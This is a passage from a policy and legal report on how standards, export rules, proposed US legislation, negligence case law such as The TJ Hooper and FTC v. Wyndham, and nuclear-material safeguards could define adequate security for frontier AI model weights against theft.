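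ETSI's standard is also not fully independent of the industry. Its 25 background references include security guidance from Google, Amazon, Cisco and Nvidia, and the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but not RAND's report on weights. A court that used the standard as an outside check on developers would partly be relying on the industry's own advice.

The standard does not bind AI companies. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no EU directive or regulation behind the standard.

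Commercial contracts may spread the standard anyway. A company that hires an outside provider must carry out a "due diligence assessment" and should make sure the provider follows the standard too. A large customer could demand compliance from a developer, and a developer could demand it from the firm that runs its servers. After a theft, a developer that had not met even these basic requirements would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

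The standard is probably so general because it applies to any business or individual that creates or adapts an AI model. The same text has to suit a small firm with a customer-service chatbot and a company whose model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Rules strict enough for that company would be unreasonable for the small firm, and ETSI did not divide models into classes that could have different rules.

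### NIST's control overlays

NIST, the US standards agency, plans to publish more specific guidance as "overlays" to SP 800-53, its widely used catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists model weights among the components the overlays will cover. The project was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST renamed it under an executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

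In January 2026 NIST released a discussion outline with the first sample controls. They are for predictive AI, and the two uses it describes are forecasting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. Two of the controls that NIST (2026) adapted are relevant to weights:

- **Least privilege (AC-6).** The organisation gives each user, service, model and data pipeline the minimum access it needs. It also considers giving each training pipeline its own identity, so that the pipeline does not share a login with other programs.
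- **Preventing exfiltration (SC-7(10)).** The organisation protects the deployed model against attackers who try to extract information about it, and tests whether they could succeed. The frequency of the tests may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

Neither control fits a frontier developer well. The outline applies the second control only to deployment and maintenance, on the grounds that theft may do less damage during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. But a leading developer's newest and most valuable weights are usually ones it has not yet deployed. The EU Code, by contrast, requires protection from development onwards.

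The outline also assumes that the organisation has already implemented the standard controls for "moderate impact" systems, which the US government defines as those whose failure would cause serious, but not severe or catastrophic, harm. NIST has said it will reconsider this assumption. The theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would belong in the highest class.

NIST has not yet released a public draft of the volume for AI developers, which is the one most likely to cover frontier weights. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a plan, "resources pending", to link the controls in the catalogue to NIST's existing guidance for developers of generative AI.

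The project is also behind schedule. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, a quarter that ended on 30 June. In late October the January outline was still the newest text on the project page. NIST hopes to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it has the money and staff.

Even the finished overlays would not bind private companies, because each organisation adapts the controls and applies them "on an as-needed basis". A government agency could still write an overlay into a contract with a developer, and a court could use one as evidence of good practice, but only after NIST publishes a version that covers frontier weights.

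### European standards under the AI Act

Europe has a stronger legal tool for turning a technical standard into a benchmark. Article 40 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) covers "harmonised" standards, which European bodies develop and the EU lists in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal duties the standard covers. A company may choose another method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough.

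Article 40 applies to general-purpose models as well as to high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. A harmonised standard on weight security could therefore largely settle what "adequate" protection means under Article 55, and would give developers more legal certainty than the Code of Practice does.

No such standard is on the way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the standards now in development focus on high-risk systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first. The EU lacks a standard because of this policy choice, which leaves the Code as its only detailed text on guarding frontier weights.

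The current work would help little, as a draft on cybersecurity for high-risk systems shows. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, comes from the two bodies responsible for the AI Act's standards. It covers "confidentiality attacks", in which someone uses a system's outputs or interfaces to work out its training data or parameters. The draft has separate requirements for preventing, detecting and responding to these attacks, repairing the system and limiting the damage, and it requires testing.

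The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. It covers an attacker who reconstructs a model by sending it millions of questions, but probably not one who bribes an engineer, steals a disk or breaks into an unpatched server, although these are more direct ways to get an exact copy of the weights.

A provider could also replace a listed measure that is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies the substitute in its technical documentation. The EU Code has a similar comply-or-explain rule, but it lets a developer replace a measure even when the original is attainable.

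The draft may become final quickly. Its public enquiry ran until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards institute's entry for the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure in which the two bodies skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well and leave any comments for the next version. If they use it for this draft, a request to add protection for stored weights would have to wait for that version.

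### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project with about 100 technical contributors, has written the most demanding controls. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, targets the highest level on RAND's scale and would mainly be used by a company close to automating AI research. The draft would keep weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated groups of computers inside a network that is cut off from the internet.

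| What the control covers | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Outside connections | None |
| Location of an enclave | A single building, with no direct network link to any other enclave |
| Links between sites on the wider network | Two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers |
| Secure work areas | No wireless devices, cameras or microphones |
| Entry without an escort | The highest of five staff clearance levels, and always two people together |
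| Programs in an enclave | Only those the developer has tested, signed and approved |

The second encryption device protects against a hidden flaw in a single supplier's product. An attacker who defeated the first device would still face another with a different design.

The main defence against theft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief who controlled every computer inside would need about 23 days to send them out. At ten kilobytes per second it would take more than six years, yet the connection could still carry over a thousand words of text every second. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, but only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave.

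This is the same control, SC-7(10) in NIST's catalogue, that appears in the January outline. NIST's version covers how often to test for leaks in a system that might screen job applicants, while the Task Force's version requires special hardware that would slow down even an intruder with full control. Two companies could both truthfully report implementing SC-7(10) when their security measures had almost nothing in common, so a court would need to know which version each had used.

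The Task Force leaves the speed limit to each developer, which chooses one to suit the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Each developer also chooses which models to protect in this way.

The draft's physical requirements come from the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. Those rules require a government official to accredit the room, but the draft has the company's chief security officer or site security manager do it. So outsiders have written strict controls, but the developer would still decide when they apply and whether it has met them.

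Even if the Task Force had the power to make the standard compulsory, it could hardly do so now, because some of what the standard requires does not yet exist. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in the security of current AI chips. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor. Chip makers' security claims also do not cover physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so the project is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

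Other obstacles are legal or practical. Private background checks may not be enough to identify a foreign agent, and companies might need new legal powers or help from the government. The strongest encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. The limits on outgoing data could also prevent a company from training one model across several distant sites, a serious drawback if its chips are spread among many data centres.

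### The export rule of January 2025

The US Commerce Department came closest to a binding federal standard for weights in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025. The rule was mainly about exports of advanced AI chips, but it also controlled the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies needed permission to send these weights to many foreign destinations, and the rule set security conditions for the places where they could hold them.

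These conditions let the government choose some of the controls. A company that wanted to run its model in a foreign data centre could not simply declare its own policy adequate. If it did not meet the conditions, it risked losing permission to operate there, which is a stronger incentive than a fine.

An export rule applies only to weights that go abroad. A developer that kept its weights in Texas would not have had to meet the conditions on foreign sites, even if its Texas data centre was easier to break into. Thieves can attack either place, so the rule left a large gap in protection.

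The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections were mostly about who could buy chips and about paperwork. The withdrawal included the security conditions for weights, so nobody learned whether companies could meet them.

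### The directive on Mythos and Fable

The next administration opposed most AI regulation but used export law itself a year later. CSIS links the administration's growing concern about AI to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a restricted release in April 2026 and could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human help. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review of such models before release, but its June executive order instead set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access.

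A binding measure followed on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

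The directive was a drastic intervention that restricted who could lawfully receive access to the models, but it was not a security standard. A security standard specifies what a developer must do to stop people from taking the weights without permission, and a licence requirement does not prevent theft.

Suppose Marlow and Pennant had received the same directive. Pennant could comply by serving only verified Americans, without changing how it guards its weights. Marlow has better security, but it would break the directive if, without a licence, it answered one question from a customer in Toronto. The customer would receive a few paragraphs of text, and the weights would never leave Marlow's servers.

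The directive might have improved security slightly by accident, because it covered foreign nationals inside the United States and could have forced a developer to remove some foreign employees' access to the models. But restricting access by nationality is a poor substitute for an insider-threat programme. An American engineer could still take a bribe, and the developer might lose some of the people who knew how to protect its systems.

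Compliance with the directive would therefore be weak evidence of due diligence in guarding weights. It would show that the developer had obeyed a limit on its customers, but a court would still need another benchmark for judging the developer's security.

Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that, as of 13 October 2026, the administration had not released the framework for the voluntary system set up in June, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered or who had been able to read it. The framework may contain security requirements for weights, but a foreign court could not compare a developer's conduct with a text it cannot see, and another government could not adopt it.

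### Who would write the standard under the federal proposals

Congress could settle the matter by ordering an agency to write security rules, but most proposals from autumn 2026 focus on testing models and blocking dangerous releases. The proposals also differ on who would decide how well a developer must guard its weights.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a proposal to impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the courts would probably decide whether they had met that duty. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

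The negotiators had not published a text. Unless the final bill directs an agency to write detailed rules, judges would have to decide what care developers must take to protect weights, as they would have done under California's vetoed SB 1047. The proposal would also override state AI laws, so developers could lose their duty to follow a published framework years before a court explained what they should do instead.

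The AI policy publication Transformer reported in December 2026 that three other proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would presumably keep choosing their own level of security.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials could use that power to insist on particular protections, and their decisions might gradually form a standard. But weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends, and a developer may use a model internally for months before asking to release it.

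The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would be well placed to see how a developer guards its weights, unlike California's officials under SB 53. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It is doubtful whether that liability would cover a thief's deliberate use of a stolen model to attack a hospital.

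Anthropic's bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would give officials much less freedom to set a standard. They could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Weak security would rarely meet that test before the weights were stolen, and blocking the release afterwards would do little good. An earlier Anthropic proposal for lawmakers was the only one of the nine frameworks in CSIS's comparison with no security measures. CSIS found this surprising, given how important it is for developers to protect their weights.

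*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026, proposes that government agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level, much as they do for nuclear material. A developer would then know in advance what protection its model needed, and could not lower the requirement by rewriting its own policy.

The record of the US states suggests that such a law would be hard to pass. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while the more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

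## How US courts and regulators gave content to reasonable security

When no law sets a level of protection, US courts ask whether a firm took reasonable care. Judges have been deciding what that vague phrase requires for about a century, often in rulings against firms that had chosen their own precautions. More recently, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has done the same for companies that hold personal data.

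### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. Each lost a barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. Its evening forecast had warned of strengthening winds, but neither tug received it because the radio sets their masters had brought did not work. The tugs' owner neither supplied nor supervised the sets.

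In *The TJ Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tug owner liable for not supplying radio receivers, even though only one coastal line routinely did so. He accepted that reasonable care is usually whatever people in a trade commonly do, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it could warn a tug of dangers its master could not otherwise discover.

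Some tugs had radios and others did not, so the owner had no settled custom to rely on. Hand could therefore decide the case without condemning the whole industry. It was enough to say that the operators who had thought a device necessary "were right, and the others too slack". Washington's Supreme Court went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), holding eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people of that age.

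Suppose one leading AI developer installed hardware that limits how fast data can leave its servers, and the others did not. On Hand's reasoning, the others could not defend themselves by pointing out that they were the majority. However, radios were cheap, and some of the strongest protections for weights are not, so a court might hesitate to fault developers that lacked them.

A claimant would also need two kinds of evidence that Hand had in the tugboat case. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater after a milder forecast, which showed what careful masters did. The master of the *Montrose* also admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening warning, which showed that a radio would have made a difference. Evidence of what careful developers do is hard to get, because developers redact much of what they publish about security. To show that a missing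 control made a difference, the claimant would have to prove that it would have stopped the actual thief. Better encryption, for instance, would not have stopped a bribed engineer.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States. A court can treat a published standard as evidence of what is reasonable, even if no law requires anyone to follow it. But under the same case law, following a standard does not guarantee a developer a defence. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), a federal appeals court repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a defendant was negligent.

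### The Hand formula, applied to one control

Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose from a New York pier in January 1944, drifted into a tanker's propeller and sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had left the evening before. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for leaving it unattended.

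The answer depends on three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner is liable for leaving out the precaution if

B < P × L

A defendant therefore owes a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability of that harm. This comparison is fair only if the precaution would remove the whole risk. Most security controls just reduce a risk, so their cost should be compared with the expected harm they would prevent.

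Pennant, the invented developer that lets 600 employees reach its weights, could move most of them to a restricted interface that lets them work with the model but not read the file. Suppose this would cost $6 million a year, including the time lost to slower research, and would prevent 60 per cent of thefts, each of which would do $2 billion of harm to other people. If the chance of a theft without the control is 1 per cent a year, the control prevents an expected 0.01 × 0.6 × $2 billion, or $12 million, of harm a year. That is twice what the control costs, so Pennant has a duty to adopt it.

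The result changes with the probability:

| Yearly chance of theft without the control | Expected harm prevented per year | Does Pennant owe the control? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.2 million | No |
| 0.5% | $6 million | Break-even |
| 1% | $12 million | Yes |
| 5% | $60 million | Yes |

Nobody can say with confidence which row applies to a real developer, because there are no confirmed public thefts from which to calculate a rate.

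Expert judgement is too coarse to supply the missing estimate of yearly risk. RAND's lowest feasibility score covers every chance of success up to 20 per cent and does not measure how often anyone tries. An operation with a 20 per cent chance of success gets the same score whether Pennant faces one every 20 years or one every 200 years. The yearly risk is 1 per cent in the first case, where Pennant has a duty to adopt the control, and 0.1 per cent in the second, where it does not.

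The size of the loss is nearly as uncertain, and it depends on whose losses are counted. If Pennant counted only its own loss from a theft, say $200 million, the control would not pay for itself until the yearly risk reached 5 per cent. At any risk between 0.5 and 5 per cent, Pennant would then reject a control that the formula requires. This is a strong reason not to let a firm's own cost calculation define reasonable care.

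The Second Circuit applied the formula by weighing the circumstances, without numbers: a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges, short January days, and an attendant who had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse. Even with the formula, it held only that someone should have been aboard during daylight working hours in those conditions. It left open whether the owner needed anyone there at night, and suggested that industry custom might settle that.

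### Wyndham and the argument from fair notice

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and since 2005 the FTC has used it against companies with weak data security. Most of them settled, but the hotel company Wyndham contested the case against it, arguing in part that nobody had told it what security the law required.

Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that hotels stored card numbers in readable text, that one system had "micros" as both its username and its password, and that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points. In the second attack, the hackers used the same kind of malware as in the first, and Wyndham did not notice for two months.

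In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation*, Wyndham argued that it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the FTC required. Judge Ambro (2015) rejected this argument. A company can demand that certainty when a court is asked to defer to an agency's reading of the law, but Wyndham had repeatedly insisted that there was no FTC reading to defer to. The court therefore had to interpret the FTC Act itself, and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the Act meant.

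The court held that the Act itself gave enough notice. Under the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. For data security, the court read this as weighing the probability and size of the harm at a given level of protection against the cost of stronger protection, a test very close to the Hand formula. Ambro conceded that the test was "far from precise" and would leave borderline cases, but wrote that a company has no right to a rule that eliminates every close call.

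The case against Wyndham was clear. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at all at certain points and did not encrypt some customer files. After the second break-in, Wyndham had good reason to expect that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the same practices, and its earlier complaint against CardSystems closely matched the one against Wyndham.

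The court agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's settlements were little help, because the companies admitted nothing and the terms concerned future conduct. It also recognised that it might be unfair to expect a business in 2008 to study complaints against other firms. It let the case go ahead without deciding whether Wyndham had broken the law.

An AI developer that stored its weights unencrypted would be in much the same position as Wyndham. RAND's lists and the EU Code's appendix have been public for long enough that the developer could hardly claim it lacked notice, although a court might give them less weight than the guidebook because neither comes from the FTC. A developer with sound basic security but no defence against foreign intelligence services would have a much better argument, since RAND's experts disagreed about what that defence requires.

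### LabMD and the order that was too vague

Wyndham lost its argument about notice before it was under any order, whereas LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, was already under an order when it won its case.

In 2005 someone violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the computer of LabMD's billing manager. Other LimeWire users could access the manager's documents folder, which came to hold a 1,718-page file with personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data-security firm, found the file in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

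An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case because the agency had not proved that the lapse had harmed consumers or was likely to. The commissioners overruled him and ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and suited to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The order also required an outside professional to assess the programme every two years for 20 years.

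In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent and that its negligence was unfair under the Act. He still found the order unenforceable because it required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" instead of prohibiting a specific practice.

Tjoflat explained the problem by imagining a later hearing. The FTC complains that LabMD has omitted some measure, x. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme needs x, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The judge cannot tell from the order which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence that a contempt finding requires. If the judge orders x anyway, the FTC can come back for y and then z, until the court is in effect running the company. An order to prevent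 employees from installing unauthorised programs, by contrast, might have been easy to enforce.

The two rulings are compatible. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, noted that the *LabMD* court seemed to avoid a conflict with *Wyndham* by not deciding whether LabMD's security was unfair. A general duty of care can be clear enough for a court to judge a company's past conduct but too vague to serve as an order backed by penalties. Any injunction in California's suit against OpenAI could face a similar objection, although *LabMD* does not bind a state court.

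Boshell pointed out in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of “Reasonable Security”* that the LabMD ruling called the enforceability of the FTC's cybersecurity settlements into question, because they generally relied on flexible, risk-based terms. The ruling also cast doubt on the agency's ability to define reasonable security case by case.

### The Safeguards Rule's move to named controls

The FTC could also make its expectations specific by issuing rules. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required it to set security standards for financial institutions, and it issued the Safeguards Rule in 2002. The rule covers firms outside the banking system, such as payday lenders and mortgage brokers.

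The original rule was close to a self-set standard. Each firm had to write a security programme appropriate to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data, identify foreseeable risks, design safeguards against them and test whether they worked. The FTC used nearly the same words in its order against LabMD. The agency began reviewing the rule in 2016, two years before the court overturned that order, so the court's decision cannot have prompted the review.

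The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) kept this structure but added specific requirements.

| | Original rule | 2021 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify foreseeable risks | A written assessment that covers set criteria |
| Encryption | Left to the firm | Generally required for customer information |
| Login | Left to the firm | Multifactor login |
| Person in charge | One or more employees | A single "Qualified Individual" |
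| Reports to the board | Left to the firm | Required periodically |

Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from the written assessment and the annual board report. According to JD Supra's *FTC Sharpens Its Cyber Enforcement Tool* (2021), the FTC modelled the changes on New York State's cybersecurity rules for financial companies. The agency postponed parts of the revision from December 2022 to June 2023, in a notice also titled *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*.

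The FTC said it wanted to give firms more guidance on building a security programme and consumers more confidence that the safeguards were reasonable. It also wanted someone to be clearly accountable. Its main example was the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, where a congressional committee found that two people who reported to different executives had shared responsibility for security. The committee blamed this division for failures of communication and oversight that contributed to the breach.

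A rule could name a control and still leave open what would satisfy it. The FTC first proposed to define encryption as any transformation of data that left a "low probability of assigning meaning" to it without a key. Critics said this was too loose, and the agency agreed that a firm might have claimed to encrypt data it had only scrambled or partly blacked out. The final definition refers to cryptographic standards without specifying one. The rule on multifactor login also leaves firms some choice, since they can use codes sent by text message for less sensitive information and stronger methods for the rest.

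The FTC declined to adopt an outside standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework, either as a requirement or as a safe harbour that would protect any firm that followed it. It doubted that detailed frameworks would suit firms of every size. A safe harbour would also have saved little work, because the agency would have had to keep checking that the standard was still good enough and, in each investigation, that the firm had followed it. If a law accepted RAND's SL3 as proof of due diligence, the government would also need the expertise to judge whether RAND's list was still good enough and whether the developer's servers met it.

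### Box-ticking and breaches

Industry groups objected that the revision was too rigid. Eric Ellman of the Consumer Data Industry Association said the association was concerned that the FTC was giving up the benefits of flexibility for a counterproductive approach to compliance. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that a risk assessment written to fixed criteria would not be "sufficiently risk based". The commissioners adopted the revision by three votes to two.

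A firm might work through the list and stop thinking about its own weaknesses. Some evidence from other industries supports this concern. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. LabMD had a policy against unauthorised software and a security programme meant to comply with federal health privacy rules, yet LimeWire stayed on the billing manager's computer for about three years.

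The FTC requires firms to use listed safeguards, including encryption and multifactor login, and also to assess their own risks and test their defences. This is better than a list alone, though a careless firm can treat the risk assessment as a formality.

Named controls could make a rule easier to enforce without reducing breaches. The Equifax example supports requiring one person to be in charge, but has little bearing on the encryption or login requirements. Comparing the number of breaches before and after June 2023 would not show whether the controls work, because attackers' methods and the number of breaches that firms detect and report also change over time.

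Wyndham's case suggests that such controls help but don't protect everything. In the first attack, the hackers guessed usernames and passwords until they reached an administrator's account, and a second login factor would probably have made that much harder. Encrypting stored card numbers would have protected them on disk, but the hackers also used software that copied data from the computers' memory, which encrypting stored files doesn't protect. Model weights have the same weakness while the model is running, and confidential computing in the EU Code is meant to address it.

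### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

The FTC developed its idea of reasonable security through a long series of cases against similar companies. Its 2006 complaint against CardSystems, for example, helped put Wyndham on notice. So few companies develop frontier AI that courts may never see enough cases to say what a typical careful developer does. The FTC can act before a theft, because the FTC Act also covers practices likely to cause injury, but it would first have to learn that a developer's security was weak.

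Theft of card numbers also tends to be discovered when the numbers are used. Wyndham learned of the second attack when customers complained about fraudulent charges, and of the third when a card company passed on similar complaints. A thief who runs a stolen model creates no such charges for anyone to notice. If criminals used one to attack a hospital, the hospital might never find out which model they used, let alone where they got it.

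The harm from a stolen model could also be much larger. The fraud at Wyndham came to about $17 per affected customer, and a large hotel company could pay the whole sum. If a stolen model helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm might exceed what its developer could ever pay. Damages would then compensate only some of the victims, and the threat of them would give the developer too little reason to invest in security.

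Finally, many of the victims might be strangers in other countries. The owners of the lost barges and their cargo could sue over the voyage, and the FTC could act for Wyndham's customers. But a hospital abroad is not a customer of the developer, and it is doubtful that its losses would count as an injury to consumers under the Act. If the hospital sued for negligence in an American court, it would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to someone the developer had never dealt with. *Wyndham* would help the hospital on one point, because Ambro held that a company does not generally escape liability for foreseeable harm just because someone else, such as a hacker, caused it more directly.

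## How nuclear material is guarded

Because plutonium and enriched uranium are dangerous and can be stolen, countries have agreed on an international benchmark for protecting them. A treaty sets principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy, recommends measures. Each state describes the attackers that its sites must defeat, and the operator of each site writes a security plan. The benchmark is fairly specific about what a government must set up, but much less specific about how strong the protection must be.

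### The Convention and its principles

Countries adopted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 1979, mainly to protect material during international transport. A 2005 amendment, which took effect only in 2016, extended it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. The Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) includes the combined text.

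Each state must have an "appropriate" system for preventing theft and sabotage, including laws and a responsible authority. It must also apply 12 fundamental principles, several of which settle who makes which decision:

- The state bases protection on its own current evaluation of the threat.
- Requirements rise with the attractiveness of the material and the harm that could follow from theft or sabotage.
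- The holder of the licence, usually the operator, has the main responsibility for carrying out the protection.
- The state licenses and inspects sites and can impose effective sanctions.
- The regulator is independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy.

"Appropriate" is as vague as the "adequate" cybersecurity that the EU's AI Act requires, and states need to apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". However, a government with no nuclear security law or no responsible authority would clearly be in breach, and another country could prove this without seeing secret documents.

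The Convention also sets duties that apply after a theft. The state must inform other countries as soon as possible if they appear to be affected, and all parties must help to recover the material if asked. Parties must make nuclear theft a crime and either prosecute or extradite any suspect found on their territory. If two states disagree about what the Convention requires and cannot settle the dispute by negotiation, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out.

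### Categories by weight

The Convention divides nuclear material into three categories, mostly by type and weight. The weights for uranium include only the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction.

| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
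| Uranium-235, enriched to 10–20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |
| Storage during international transport | As for Category II, with access only for people whose trustworthiness has been checked, and guards in close contact with response forces | Constant surveillance, a physical barrier and few entry points | An area with controlled access |

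Six kilograms of uranium-235 falls into Category I if the uranium is enriched to 25 per cent but Category III if enriched to 15 per cent, because less enriched uranium is much harder to turn into a weapon. Some used reactor fuel may be placed one category lower while it is intensely radioactive, presumably because a thief would be unlikely to survive carrying it away.

An operator therefore cannot justify a lower category, because an inspector who weighs the material and measures its enrichment will get the same result. Countries have also copied the table into their own law. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces the IAEA's version in *Appendix M to Part 110*.

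The levels of protection in the last row are binding only for material in international transport, including storage along the way. For material that stays in one country, the Convention requires protection to increase with the danger but does not set a minimum for each category. The withdrawn US export rule had a similar gap for model weights kept in the United States.

### The IAEA's recommendations

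The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection* (2011), also known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, recommends that states set requirements for protecting nuclear material in use, in storage and in transit, based on the threat and the possible consequences of theft or sabotage.

In *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, Bunn, Holgate and colleagues describe the fifth revision of these recommendations as a significant improvement on earlier ones. It was the first to recommend protection against insiders and against cyberattacks on security, safety and accounting systems. It also called for regular "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to defeat a site's guards.

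The recommendations are not binding, but a state cannot easily dismiss them as one organisation's opinion. According to the IAEA, "should" in its nuclear security guidance indicates an international consensus that states need to take the recommended measure or an equivalent one. This resembles the comply-or-explain rule in the EU Code, except that the state does not have to explain itself.

### The design basis threat and the security plan

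A design basis threat is a state's description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, including their number, weapons, skills and any help from insiders. It serves the same purpose as the security goal in an AI developer's framework, but the government writes it.

The IAEA's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, describes how to assess threats to nuclear material. Intelligence agencies, police and regulators first collect information on possible attackers and identify those with the ability and motive to cause unacceptable harm. They group these attackers into types, adjust the descriptions for policy reasons and adapt them to particular sites. The guide suggests reviewing the result about every 12 to 18 months.

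Officials should not leave an attacker off the list of those a site must defend against just because the site's existing defences would stop it. If they did, the operator might later remove those defences because no listed attacker justified them.

The policy adjustments leave a state considerable freedom. A state has reason to assume a stronger attacker if its intelligence is uncertain, but it may also assume a weaker one because of the cost of protection. Two neighbouring states facing the same armed groups could therefore both follow the guide and plan for different numbers of attackers. The IAEA's model threat is essentially a form, with entries such as "Insert a number" for the size of the group and "Insert yes or no" for whether its members are willing to die.

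The state must also decide which attackers are too strong for an operator to handle alone. The state is mainly responsible for stopping those attackers, although the operator may have to help.

Regulators can use their description of the threat in two ways. Under a prescriptive approach, they keep it to themselves and give operators a list of measures. Under a performance-based approach, they share it with the operator, which designs its own defences and describes them in a security plan. The site can operate once the regulator has evaluated and approved the plan. Some states combine the two approaches.

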